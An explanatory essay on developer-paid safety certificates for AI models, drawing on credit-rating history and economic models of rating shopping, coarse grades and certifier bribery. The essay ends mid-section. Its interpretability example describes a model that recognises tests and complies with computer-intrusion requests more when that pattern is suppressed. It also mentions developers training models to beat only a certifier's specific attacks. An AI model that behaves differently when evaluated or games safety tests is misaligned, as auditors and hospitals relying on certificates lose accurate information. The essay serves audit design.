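# Graded safety certificates for AI models and the risk of inflated ratings

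## What a graded safety certificate is and who pays for it

A graded safety certificate is an outside body's verdict on how safe an AI model is. The outside body, called the certifier, examines evidence about the model and gives it one grade from a short scale, such as Poor, Fair, Good or Excellent. These grades are coarse, meaning that two models with the same grade can differ a good deal in safety.

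A hospital that wants to buy an AI model seldom has staff who can test it, and the developer keeps much of the relevant information secret. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They expect several groups to rely on the findings. Businesses and government agencies could share one assessment instead of each making their own. Insurers, some of which now exclude AI-related harm altogether, would get data for underwriting. A company using a model could show a court that it had taken recognised precautions.

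Bond investors have used similar grades for more than a century. Borrowers have paid for most of them since about 1970, and in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high grades to mortgage-backed bonds that later collapsed. A developer that chooses and pays its own certifier is in roughly the same position as those borrowers, so it matters who pays the certifier under the AI audit laws and proposals of 2026.

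### One certificate from start to finish

A developer that hopes to sell a new model to hospitals might find that their purchasing officers ask for a certificate. The developer would then invite offers from three certifiers, pick one and sign a contract. Under present practice, that contract would be private. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate confidential terms case by case, including how much the evaluator may see and publish, and that sometimes even the evaluator's name is kept secret. The money for evaluations comes from philanthropy and from developers. When the developer pays the certifier, and usually chooses it, the arrangement is called developer-pays. The bond market's equivalent is called issuer-pays, where the issuer is the company or government that sells the bond.

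Next, the developer hands over safety evidence: test results, checks of safeguards and records of how the company works. Suppose the certifier sends the model 1,000 requests for help breaking into a hospital's computers, and the model complies with 12. That 1.2 per cent failure rate is safety evidence based entirely on the model's outputs.

Interpretability evidence comes from the model's internal computations. A model produces each word through many layers of arithmetic, and a certifier with enough access can record the intermediate numbers, called activations. Suppose the certifier finds a pattern in them that appears when the model treats a conversation as a test. The pattern is present in most of the 1,000 trials, and the model complies far more often when the certifier suppresses it. The 1.2 per cent figure would then be a poor guide to what a real intruder could obtain, and the certifier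 could not have learned this by counting refusals.

The two kinds of evidence require different access. Anyone with an account can send requests to a model, but only people to whom the developer gives internal access can see its activations. Brundage and colleagues treat querying the model from outside as the minimum for an audit, and expect that greater confidence will require access to activations, to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or to versions without safety guardrails. These are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the certifier sees only what its contract allows, which limits the faults it can find.

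The certifier then reports its result to the developer in private. This is useful because the developer can correct factual errors and repair a weak safeguard before anyone relies on it. But the hospitals have not seen the mark, so if it is Fair and the contract leaves publication to the developer, the developer can withhold it and try another certifier.

If the developer gets a Good and publishes it, the hospital sees the rating and perhaps a summary, but not the 12 successful requests. The hospital also may not know whether the certifier examined the version on offer, because developers run many versions of a model at once with different safeguards. An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the model version and safety settings it is based on, and to lapse or go back for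 review when those change materially.

### A grade of the model and a level of assurance

The hospital also needs to know how thoroughly the certifier investigated, which is called the audit's assurance level. This level is independent of the grade, so a certifier can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor, or can form a favourable impression from little evidence.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, limited assurance, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly querying it from outside and reading a limited set of internal documents. Moderate assurance takes months or longer. The auditor gets partial access to the system's internals, interviews people across the company and re-runs some of the company's own tests. High assurance takes years and requires full access to the models. Very high assurance, the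 top level, adds continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive. In January 2026 they judged that limited assurance was the highest level reached in current practice and that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

An Excellent at limited assurance may deserve less trust than a Good at high assurance, because an auditor at the two lower assurance levels can find honest mistakes but is less likely to find deliberate deception. A certifier that looks for three weeks will also tend to find fewer faults than one that looks for a year, so a developer could get a better grade by paying for less scrutiny. If the certificate shows the grade without the assurance level, readers cannot see that the developer did this.

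### Credit ratings and the switch to issuer-pays

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, describes the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, which runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB and BB down to D, for a borrower that has already defaulted, with pluses and minuses at most steps. Bonds rated BBB− or above are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative". S&P's ratings refer to the probability of default, while those from Moody's and Fitch also take into account how much the lender would lose. These three agencies issue about 95 per cent of all outstanding ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

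Fund managers, banks and insurers use ratings to choose bonds, and regulators use them to decide which bonds are safe enough for banks and insurers to hold. In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in "recognized rating manuals". In White's view this gave the judgments of private firms the force of law. Insurance regulators, pension regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later did the same. Although regulators came to rely on ratings, the law bars the SEC from regulating their substance, and the SEC (2025) warns that a rating agency's registration is no "seal of approval".

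For their first sixty years, the credit rating agencies sold their opinions to investors. John Moody published a manual of railway-bond ratings in 1909, and the firms that became S&P and Fitch copied the idea and the business model. The agencies shifted to charging bond issuers in steps between 1968 and 1970, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021), a history that draws on the SEC's archives. S&P began to charge cities and states in 1968, and Moody's announced fees for corporate bonds in October 1970.

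Nobody has thoroughly established why bond rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers, but White offers two likely reasons. Cheap photocopying threatened sales of the agencies' manuals, since one subscriber could copy ratings for others. Regulators had also made ratings a condition of selling bonds to banks and insurers, so issuers needed ratings and agencies could make them pay.

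The conflict of interest was plain from the start, because an issuer could threaten to take its business to a more generous agency. When the *New York Times* asked an S&P vice-president about this in 1968, he denied any conflict. Smith and Wright found that some SEC staff thought ratings too unreliable to write into the commission's rules, partly because of the Penn Central railway. A division of Moody's had rated the railway's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before its bankruptcy in 1970. Penn Central failed some months before Moody's started billing corporate bond issuers, so the case is better evidence that ratings could be badly wrong than that fees had made them so. The SEC still wrote ratings into its capital rule for securities firms in 1975. The final text required two ratings where a draft had required one, possibly as a check on inflated ratings.

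The effect of the switch on the grades themselves is harder to establish. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, an article in the *Journal of Finance*, cites a finding by Jiang, Stanford and Xie that S&P gave corporate borrowers more favourable ratings after it began charging them in 1974, a date consistent with S&P having charged cities and states first. However, White knows of no noticeable case in the 1980s and 1990s of an agency giving way to an issuer, and he points to two studies in which standards for a given grade, if anything, became stricter from the 1970s onwards. Both sets of findings can be right, since standards could have loosened once at the switch and then slowly tightened. Together, they rule out the idea that standards decline steadily from the moment the rated party pays.

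### The case for issuer-pays

The best argument for issuer-pays is that the agency can publish its ratings for everyone at no charge. An agency funded by subscriptions has to withhold its ratings from people who have not paid, so small investors go without. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a think-tank paper defending the model, adds that publication exposes the agencies to daily scrutiny from markets, journalists and academics.

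Rating agencies that sell subscriptions to investors have found it hard to survive. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models their competition with issuer-paid agencies and finds that investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but cannot dominate, partly because other investors free-ride on what subscribers have bought. In line with the model, White counted one agency that charged only investors among the ten registered in the United States in 2013. In Britain, the only investor-paid firm listed in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* had 1.90 per cent of the market.

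Access is the other advantage. Wasserbacher and Spindler (2024), in *Credit Ratings*, note that a rating normally begins with a request from the company, and that agencies see privileged information from its management. A borrower that has asked for a rating has reason to share that information. Fees also pay for analysts to read it. According to figures collected by Smith and Wright, the agencies had a handful of analysts before the switch, while in 1995 S&P had 800 and Moody's 560. Access probably matters more for AI than for bonds, because an outsider can learn a lot about a listed company from its accounts, but no public document contains a model's activations.

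Changing who pays for ratings does not remove conflicts of interest. Mandel observes that a fund buying a bond benefits from a cautious rating because it lowers the price, but once the fund owns the bond, it wants the agency to be slow to downgrade. A hospital that has built a model into its daily work would have similar reasons to want to avoid a downgrade.

These are real advantages, though issuer payment allows free publication but does not guarantee it. The SEC describes a growing business in private ratings, which the rating agency shows only to the issuer or to chosen investors. Insurers use these ratings to work out how much capital they must hold. A confidential certificate paid for by the developer would have the conflict of interest without the main benefit that is supposed to justify developer payment.

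A grader can also issue an unsolicited grade, which the rated party neither requests nor pays for. Some groups already grade AI developers this way, using public documents. Such graders give up the access that a developer could grant them. In the bond market, unsolicited ratings also raised the worry that an agency could threaten an issuer with a harsh rating unless it became a client.

### Why average grades rise

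Rating shopping is the practice of obtaining or previewing several ratings and publishing only the best. Catering is when a certifier loosens its standard to win or keep a client. Both can lead to the main concern, grade inflation, in which a grade comes to cover worse quality than it did before, or than an unpaid grader would allow. Shopping can inflate grades even when every certifier is honest. Three careful certifiers will sometimes disagree about the same model, and a developer that always publishes the highest of their three ratings will on average publish one that is too high.

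A rising average does not by itself show any of this. Suppose that five of ten models earn Good, counted as 3, and five earn Fair, counted as 2, for an average of 2.5. A year later the published average is about 2.8. Three of the developers with a Fair may have repaired their safeguards and earned a Good, or the certifier may have lowered its standards and moved the same three up. Either change gives exactly 2.8. Or nothing may have changed except that four developers with a Fair did not publish their grades, leaving five Goods and one Fair, an average of 2.83.

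The remaining possibility is that the scale shifted. The certifier applies the same rule as before, such as "Good if fewer than 2 per cent of attacks succeed", but the same result no longer indicates the same level of safety. The attacks in its test may be a year old, so developers have learned to block them while real attackers have moved on to others. Three models now pass without being any safer, and the average is again 2.8.

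Telling the four apart takes more than the published grades.

| Cause | What has changed | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The models are safer | Rates of harm in use for each grade and year; old and new models put through one fixed test that developers have not seen |
| Selective publication | Which grades the public sees | A register of every engagement, including withdrawn and unpublished results; or unsolicited grades for all models |
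| Looser standards | The quality or depth of evidence that earns a mark | The raw results and assurance level behind each grade; old case files that graders mark again without knowing the first grade |
| A shifting scale | What a given result means | Dated versions of the tests and criteria, with old and new versions applied to the same models; evidence on how threats and uses have changed |

More than one cause can operate at once, and the credit market shows how hard it can be to separate them. Mandel discusses an OECD comparison of one agency's ratings in 2007 and 2017. At the same grade, borrowers in 2017 had more debt relative to their earnings and cash flow. The agency may have loosened its standard, but interest rates had also fallen, which lets a company carry more debt, so the same ratio of debt to earnings may have meant less risk than it did ten years earlier. Debt ratios alone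 can't show whether the standard changed. We would also need to know how often borrowers at each grade went on to default, over good years and bad.

Selective publication is even harder to observe, because the evidence for it is grades that nobody released. Wasserbacher and Spindler believe that companies seldom withdraw a request for a credit rating after the first discussions, but they give no count. For AI models, the confidential contracts prevent outsiders from making one. Credit analysts can at least check the original grade against later defaults, which are public and dated. A model's failure may become known only if a user notices and reports it, and people may then disagree about whether the model or the hospital's use of it was at fault.

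## Theory: what a coarse grade tells buyers

A certifier that has run 1,000 attacks on an AI model knows the failure rate to a decimal place, but it may publish only the word "Good". The US Energy Star label for appliances works similarly. An appliance needs an outside test of its energy use to earn the label, but the label shows only that the result fell below a limit. Cheaper testing cannot be the whole reason for coarse grades, because the certifier has already paid for the measurement when it rounds the number.

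Economists study what grades tell buyers using simplified markets in which buyers cannot see a product's quality. If every seller knows its quality and can prove it for free, nobody needs a grade. The seller of the best product proves its quality, buyers then think less of everyone who stayed silent, the next-best seller does the same, and so on down to the worst. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces this "unraveling" argument to papers from around 1980. Later work showed that it fails when proof is costly, or when buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has any results to hide. Both conditions hold for AI models, since audits are expensive and the contracts are usually confidential.

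### Why an honest certifier might round

Coarse grades can attract sellers who would not apply for exact grades. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows this for a certifier whose only aim is to give buyers the most accurate estimates it can. In the model, each seller knows its own quality and cannot change it. Applying is voluntary and costs every seller the same, and the certifier measures quality without error. An applicant's payoff is the market's estimate of its quality minus the application cost, while a seller that does not apply gets the market's estimate of the quality of uncertified products.

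Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The variance, the average squared gap between a product's true quality and buyers' estimate of it, measures how much buyers still don't know. With no certificates, buyers estimate every product at 50, and the variance is about 833.

Suppose applying costs 40 and the certifier publishes exact scores. If everyone below some quality x stays out, buyers value uncertified products at x/2. The seller at x is indifferent when x − 40 = x/2, so x = 80 and only the top fifth apply. Buyers know the quality of those products exactly but value all the others at 40, and the remaining variance is about 427.

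If the certifier instead publishes only pass or fail, with the pass mark at 50, passers average 75 and the rest average 25. A pass therefore raises the market's estimate by 50 points, which is more than the cost of 40, so every seller above 50 applies. The variance falls to about 208. A seller at 60 would have stayed out under exact grading but now applies, because buyers will estimate its product at 75.

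At a cost of 10, exact grading is instead the more informative scheme. It draws everyone above 20 and leaves a variance of only about 7, while pass-fail still leaves 208. The two schemes are equally informative at a cost of about 31.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, which gives middling products a plain pass and the best products an exact score. In this example, it beats the other two schemes.

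| Application cost | What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Exact score | Above 80 | 427 |
| 40 | Pass above 50 | Above 50 | 208 |
| 40 | Pass from 40 to 80, exact score above 80 | Above 40 | 107 |
| 10 | Exact score | Above 20 | 7 |
| 10 | Pass above 50 | Above 50 | 208 |
| 10 | Pass from 10 to 20, exact score above 20 | Above 10 | 2 |

They prove that if applying costs anything, exact grading is never the most informative scheme, and either pass-fail or honors always is. Adding a narrow pass band just below the exactly graded products brings in new applicants, and buyers lose little information because products in the band are similar in quality. Scales with several grades, such as Fair, Good and Excellent, can be best when buyers already expect more of some sellers than of others. An unknown developer might pay for a Fair that may be of no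 use to a well-known one.

The theory predicts coarse labels where certification is voluntary and fine ones where it is mandatory. In a database of environmental labels, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may prefer detailed labels for other reasons. Applying for an AI certificate takes staff time and lets outsiders near the company's secrets, so a coarse grade could well be more informative if certification is voluntary.

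### Lowering the pass mark

Suppose the certifier in the pass-fail example lowers its pass mark from 50 to 30. The average score of certified products falls from 75 to 65, but the certificate looks the same. The average for uncertified products also falls, from 25 to 15, although no product has changed. The variance rises from 208 to about 308. Buyers who know about the new mark will revise their estimates, but those who don't will overrate the average certified product by 10 points and one that only just passed by nearly 45.

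The certifier now has more customers, because 70 sellers in every hundred can get a pass, up from 50. A pass is still worth 50 points to an applicant, since both averages fell by the same amount. If the certifier charges the full 50 and applying costs nothing else, its income per hundred sellers rises from 2,500 to 3,500. With a pass mark just above zero, it would earn nearly 5,000.

Lizzeri's (1999) *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* reaches this extreme in a model of a single profit-maximising certifier. Sellers know their quality, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and the certifier commits in advance to a fee and to a rule for what it will reveal. Its best policy is to reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it still captures much of the value of the trade. Sellers pay for this certificate because buyers would assume that any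 product without one is of the worst quality. In the uniform example, a certifier publishing exact scores could earn at most 1,250 per hundred sellers, by charging 25 and attracting the top half. Buyers in Lizzeri's model are not deceived, because they know that the certificate means almost nothing and pay accordingly.

Few real certificates are that empty, and the result depends on its assumptions. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, although competition for the same client can also make grades worse, as the next section describes. The form of the fee also matters. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier that may charge more for better certificates can earn its maximum profit while disclosing everything. A certifier limited to one flat fee has to make its certificate worth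 buying for weak sellers too, so it groups them with stronger ones. After 2008, reformers proposed flat upfront fees so that rating agencies would earn nothing extra from a generous rating. The paper's model leaves out dishonest grading, so it does not show that the information lost under flat fees outweighs this benefit.

In Lizzeri's model, sellers also know everything about their products, which no AI developer does. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies a monopoly certifier whose sellers know only part of the truth and whose tests could uncover the rest. The certifier offers a public menu of contracts, and each seller's choice reveals what it already knew. But the certifier holds back new test results, even though testing costs it nothing. Informative tests benefit sellers who expect to do well, and the certifier must let those sellers keep part of the gain so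 that they don't choose contracts meant for weaker sellers. In the paper's main example, the most profitable menu includes no new test information. That would be a serious defect in a safety certificate, since buyers want an outside audit largely to find faults the developer has missed.

### Rejections that buyers never see

A certifier can also withhold the fact that a seller applied. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) models sellers who do not know at first whether their product is high quality, low quality or unacceptable. A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, a lenient one passes both high- and low-quality products, and neither makes mistakes. A seller that the strict certifier turns down can apply to the lenient one after some delay. Buyers refuse uncertified products, and may learn of a rejection only by accident.

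Suppose a high-quality product is worth 100 and a low-quality one 40, half of acceptable products are of each type, and a delay costs a tenth of the price. If all sellers went straight to the lenient certifier, a product with its certificate would sell for 70. Any one seller could then do better by trying the strict certifier first. Half the time it would get 100, and the other half it would hide the rejection, go to the lenient certifier, and collect 63 after the delay, for an average of 81.5. But every seller has the same incentive. Once they all try the strict certifier first, buyers know that the strict certifier rejected any product with a lenient certificate, so they pay only 40 for it. Sellers then average 68, less than if they had all gone straight to the lenient certifier.

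A rule that made every rejection public would change this. A seller who tried the strict certifier first could then expect 68 whatever the others did, so all sellers would choose the lenient certificate and get 70. Sellers would be slightly better off, but buyers could no longer tell high quality from low. Farhi and colleagues prove that such a rule never harms sellers in their basic model but can help or harm buyers. When sellers can invest in quality, the rule can even lead to low investment where it would otherwise have been high.

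This result counts against a public register of AI audits, but it assumes sophisticated buyers, who know that a lenient certificate probably follows a rejection. Farhi and colleagues accept that the case for publication is stronger if buyers are naive. A hospital that kept paying 70 for lenient certificates would overpay by 30 each time, and a register would reveal this.

Certifiers are unlikely to publish rejections by choice. Even a strict certifier with no rivals earns more by keeping them secret, because sellers will pay more to apply if a rejection can't embarrass them. Farhi and colleagues cite a 2008 SEC report, which said that a bond issuer unhappy with a proposed rating could pay a "break-up fee" and the agency might never publish the rating.

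The lenient certifier can also make its certificate more attractive by issuing several grades. The seller of a good product can then show its quality without first taking the risk of applying to a stricter certifier. In the model, the lenient certifier issues several grades when fine grading is cheap, sellers are in a hurry and revealing their quality doesn't hurt them on average. Farhi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why credit ratings have so many grades, since regulated investors pay extra for the safest bonds and issuers want to reach those investors.

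Asseyer and Weksler, by contrast, find that a less precise test can tell buyers more. In their model, sellers don't initially know the quality of their own products, buy a test and may hide the result. A profit-seeking certifier sells a precise test at a price that only some sellers pay, and those with bad results pass themselves off as untested. A regulator who wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise test that groups the worst results together, because the certifier would then sell it to everyone and sellers would publish the results. As illustrations, they note that only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, which has around 20 steps, while Energy Star, with three possible outcomes, covers 96 per cent of the US dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the model. The model also requires that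 owners of better products lose more by selling them, which fits bonds better than software, since a developer still has the software after selling it.

### Vague grades and bribes

Coarse or noisy grades can also make a certifier harder to corrupt. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013 working paper, published in 2016 as *Imprecise information disclosure and truthful certification*) models a certifier that stays in business indefinitely and meets a new producer in each period. The producer's investment raises the chance that its product is high quality. The certifier can offer a guaranteed top certificate in return for a bribe. Buyers learn a product's true quality by using it, and they never trust the certifier again if a bad product carried a top certificate.

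Suppose a good product is worth 100 and a bad one nothing, and that producers invest enough to make half of the products good. If the certifier reveals quality exactly, it can charge a fee of 50, which only producers of good products pay, and earn 25 per period on average. The producer of a bad product would pay up to 100 for a false certificate. The certifier therefore stays honest only if its future business is worth at least 100, or four periods' income.

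Now suppose the certifier gives the top certificate to two-thirds of the good products, picked at random, and a second certificate to everything else. A quarter of the products with the second certificate are good, so they sell for 25. All producers pay a fee of 25, which leaves investment and the certifier's income unchanged. But a bad product now sells for 25 with an honest certificate, so a false top certificate adds only 75. The certifier stays honest if its future business is worth at least three periods' income. A certifier whose future business is worth three and a half periods' income would be honest under the vague rule and corrupt under the exact one. Pollrich and Wagner warn that banning vague grades could leave such a market without any honest certifier.

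The argument assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate. If an AI model's hidden fault takes years to appear, or nobody traces the harm back to it, the certifier has less to lose by issuing a false certificate under either rule. The vagueness also comes from a lottery that denies some good products the top mark, which a safety certifier would struggle to defend to the developers who lost. A wide band called Good might have a similar effect if it narrowed the gap in value between grades, but if that gap stayed large, developers would still have a strong incentive to bribe the certifier.

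### Improving just enough to cross a boundary

When sellers can change the quality of their products, the position of a grade boundary affects how hard they try to improve them. With a pass mark of 50 and the buyers' estimates above, raising a product from 49 to 51 adds 50 points to its market value, while raising it from 51 to 99 adds nothing. Similarly, if an AI certifier awards a Good when fewer than 2 per cent of attacks succeed, a developer at 2.3 per cent has a strong reason to reach 1.9, but a developer already at 1.9 gains nothing by reaching 0.5 unless the threshold for an Excellent lies in between.

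Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, models sellers who differ in how cheaply they can produce quality and who control exactly what quality they produce. The market pays what it expects a product to be worth given its grade, so sellers choose only the lowest quality that earns a given grade. A pass at 50 then indicates a quality of 50, whereas it indicated an average of 75 when quality was fixed. If the pass mark fell to 30, sellers who had been working to reach 50 would stop at 30, though others who had given up on 50 might now improve. Xiao notes that sellers would no longer cluster exactly at the pass mark if investment affected quality partly by chance, as it surely does in AI development.

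A boundary can also push sellers to improve more than full disclosure would. Some who would have stopped at 45 will work to reach 50 if a lower score earns them nothing. Xiao finds that pass-fail grading produces the highest average quality when most sellers are highly able, and that a minimum standard with exact scores above it works better when abilities cluster in the middle. A for-profit certifier is less likely to choose the best rule. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), such a certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

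Sellers put some of their effort into earning the label rather than improving the product. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Labels*, treats each grade as a prize that sellers spend money to win, with their underlying quality fixed. The spending wasted at a boundary between grades is the jump in reward across it, multiplied by a measure of how hard it is to keep weaker sellers from imitating stronger ones. In this model, exact certification is too fine even if measuring is free, because merging a small group at the bottom saves more in wasted effort than buyers lose in information. A developer that trains its model to refuse only the particular attacks in a certifier's test is spending money in this way.

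Chance also affects grades near a boundary, although most of these theories assume perfect measurement. A model that fails 2.2 per cent of the time in the long run has about a three in ten chance of failing fewer than 20 of 1,000 independent attacks and earning a Good.

### Publishing the score behind the grade

If the certifier printed the score next to the grade, buyers would value a model that scored 51 according to that score, and its developer would be rewarded for each further point of improvement. A hospital could see that a model graded Good had 19 failures when the limit was 20. Lowering the pass mark would matter much less, because buyers could ignore the grade and use the score.

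However, a grade with a score attached is exact grading, and under a voluntary scheme it would drive away some applicants. At a cost of 40, sellers between 50 and 80 would drop out and buyers would know less than before, although at a cost of 10 buyers would know far more. Pollrich and Wagner's vague certificates reduce the temptation to sell false results, and exact scores could bring some of it back.

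The objection about participation no longer applies if the law requires every seller to have a certificate. There is also some evidence against another common defence of coarse grades, that people find exact figures confusing. Harbaugh and Rasmusen report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, considered replacing the figures on its mandatory appliance label with stars, but concluded from its own tests that consumers learned most from exact energy costs. Hospital purchasing officers should be able to use a failure rate at least as well as consumers use energy costs, if they know which attacks it covers.

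A voluntary scheme could instead publish its pass mark, the date of every change to it and the average score of the products holding each grade. Buyers would see the average score of passing products fall from 75 to 65, and no seller would have to reveal a mediocre score. Sellers would still have a reason to stop improving once they were just above the pass mark. And because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, an average might cover just two or three certificates and reveal individual scores that the certifier had promised to keep private.

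## Theory: how payment by the graded party raises grades

Most of the certifiers in the previous section measured quality without error, so a second certifier applying the same standard would have agreed with the first. Real certifiers make errors, which a developer can exploit by rating shopping even if every certifier is honest. The developer can also look for a certifier that will relax its standard for a fee. Whether it finds one depends largely on what the certifier would lose if buyers found out.

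### Three honest certifiers

Suppose a certifier's measurement of an AI model equals the model's true safety plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and their standard deviation measures their typical size. If the model's true safety is half a standard deviation below the pass mark, it should fail, but 31 per cent of the time the error raises the measurement enough for it to pass.

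If the developer goes to three certifiers whose errors are independent, the probability that all three fail the model is 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69, or 33 per cent. The developer needs only one certificate, so it has a 67 per cent chance of getting what it needs. In general, if each certifier passes the model with probability p, the chance of at least one pass from n certifiers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same calculation applies to repeated attempts with one certifier, if it draws a fresh set of attacks each time.

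If the noise were a quarter as large, the same model would lie two standard deviations below the pass mark. One certifier would pass it about 2 per cent of the time, and at least one of three would pass it about 7 per cent of the time, so shopping would still triple the developer's chances. A certifier that draws its attacks at random can cut its sampling error to a quarter by using sixteen times as many, say 16,000 instead of 1,000. Using more attacks won't help where certifiers disagree for other reasons, such as which kinds of attack to include or what counts as a harmful answer.

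Certifiers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If all three use the same published attacks and the same software to mark the answers, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second or third opinion is less likely to give the developer a higher grade.

| Correlation between the certifiers' errors | Chance that at least one of three passes the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
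| 0.9 | 41% |
| 1 | 31% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, shopping adds ten percentage points to the model's chance of passing. At a correlation of 1 it adds nothing, but the model still passes 31 per cent of the time, and when it does, all three certifiers are wrong. A common test would therefore reduce shopping without necessarily making any grade more accurate.

### When a seller hides a rating

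The example assumes that the developer hides its bad results. Hiding them is not always in a seller's interest, because a second opinion makes buyers more certain of what they are getting, and they may pay more for that certainty. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, work out when a seller profits from hiding results.

In their theory, an issuer sells a fixed quantity of an asset to investors who dislike risk. Two rating agencies can each estimate what the asset will pay. Their estimates are honest and correct on average, but noisy. The issuer can buy a private "shadow rating" from one agency and, after seeing it, decide whether to buy another from the second. It then chooses which of the ratings it bought to publish, if any, and pays a further fee for each one it publishes. The investors then bid for the asset in an auction. An asset is more "complex" in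 this theory if its ratings are noisier.

Investors pay the payoff they expect minus a discount for risk. Publishing a low rating reduces that payoff but also shrinks the discount, because two estimates leave less uncertainty than one. In the paper's numerical example, investors initially expect a payoff of 10 with a variance of 0.5, the issuer has 2.5 units to sell, and publishing a rating costs 0.3. Suppose the errors in the ratings have a variance of 1.

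If the shadow ratings are 10.2 and 9.8, the issuer will raise 22.41 by publishing the higher one and 22.75 by publishing both. The extra certainty is worth slightly more than the fee, so the issuer publishes both. If the ratings are 11 and 9, publishing only the higher one raises 23.06 and publishing both again raises 22.75, so the issuer hides the 9. Both pairs average 10, so investors who saw both ratings would have valued the asset the same in each case.

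Noisier ratings therefore lead to more bias. When there is little noise, the two ratings are nearly the same, so the issuer gains almost nothing by choosing between them. As noise increases, the ratings differ more, more issuers buy a second one to have a choice, and the published ratings rise further above the truth. In the numerical example, this continues until the standard deviation of the noise reaches 2, nearly three times that of the payoff. Investors then give ratings so little weight that issuers stop buying them, which also ends the bias.

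On this account, published ratings could become inflated without the agencies becoming less honest. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the early 1970s, mostly on fairly simple bonds, but the bias may not have appeared until they began to sell large amounts of complex mortgage securities. That would fit White's observation that there was no noticeable case of an agency giving in to an issuer in the 1980s and 1990s.

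Issuers that can choose which ratings to publish may also prefer products that are hard to rate, because the best rating tends to be higher when ratings vary more. If they had to publish every rating, they would want a simple product, because noise would only make investors more uncertain. An AI developer might similarly prefer a certificate for "trustworthiness", on which certifiers could differ widely, to one that measures the share of a fixed set of attacks that succeed.

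All of this assumes that investors treat a lone rating as an ordinary honest estimate and never wonder whether the issuer is holding back a lower one. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that this describes a market that has just changed, because investors who had learned from years of simple bonds that published ratings were unbiased would need a long run of results from complex bonds to discover otherwise. AI certificates have no such history, so buyers have less reason to trust them at first, but they also have no record from which to estimate the size of the bias.

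### More certifiers, or buyers who pay

Competition among agencies makes ratings shopping worse. Skreta and Veldkamp show that if the issuer publishes only its best rating, adding agencies never reduces the bias, and increases it if issuers use the extra choice. Competition may also make shadow ratings cheaper, so that issuers buy more of them. In the example above, a developer that tries two certifiers has a 52 per cent chance that at least one passes the unsafe model. The chance rises to 84 per cent with five certifiers and about 97 per cent with ten.

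In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn, but there the certifiers control what buyers see. In this example, the developer chooses which results hospitals see, and hospitals do not suspect that any are withheld. The number of certifiers matters less than who controls publication. If the developer had to publish all three results and hospitals followed the majority, the unsafe model would pass only 23 per cent of the time, less often than with a single certifier.

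Having investors order and pay for the ratings removes the motive to shop for a favorable one. Some funds are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, and they would welcome an inflated rating because it would give them more bonds to choose from. But once a fund is allowed to buy a bond, it bids based on everything it knows, so the inflated rating has little effect on the price.

However, investors may not buy ratings at all. Others can infer part of what subscribers learn from the asset's price, without paying. The cost per subscriber also depends on how many subscribe. Suppose an audit of an AI model costs $1 million and its results are worth $50,000 to each of 100 hospitals. If all of them subscribe, each pays $10,000 and gains $40,000. But the first to subscribe would have to pay the full $1 million if no others joined, and the price stays above $50,000 until 20 have joined. Full subscription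 and no subscription are therefore both stable outcomes, though the hospitals would be much better off if they all subscribed. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that even biased ratings paid for by issuers may be better than none. They add that a few large buyers can keep the market from collapsing if the information is worth its full cost to them alone. A national health service might be such a buyer, but a single hospital probably would not be.

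They also consider requiring issuers to publish every rating. In theory this solves the problem, but agencies can pass off an early rating as informal advice, and an issuer can change the product slightly so that the earlier rating no longer applies. The second loophole would be especially easy for AI developers to use, because they change their models constantly. A rule would have to specify how different a new version must be before the developer can leave out the old version's failures. Another option is to have a single regulated agency rate everything. Issuers could then no longer choose between agencies, but the agency would have little reason to do its work well.

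### Relaxing the standard for a fee

Unlike the agencies discussed so far, those in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) can lie. An agency announces its fee and then examines an investment, which is equally likely to be good or bad. It shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency that reports honestly on a bad investment earns nothing from it.

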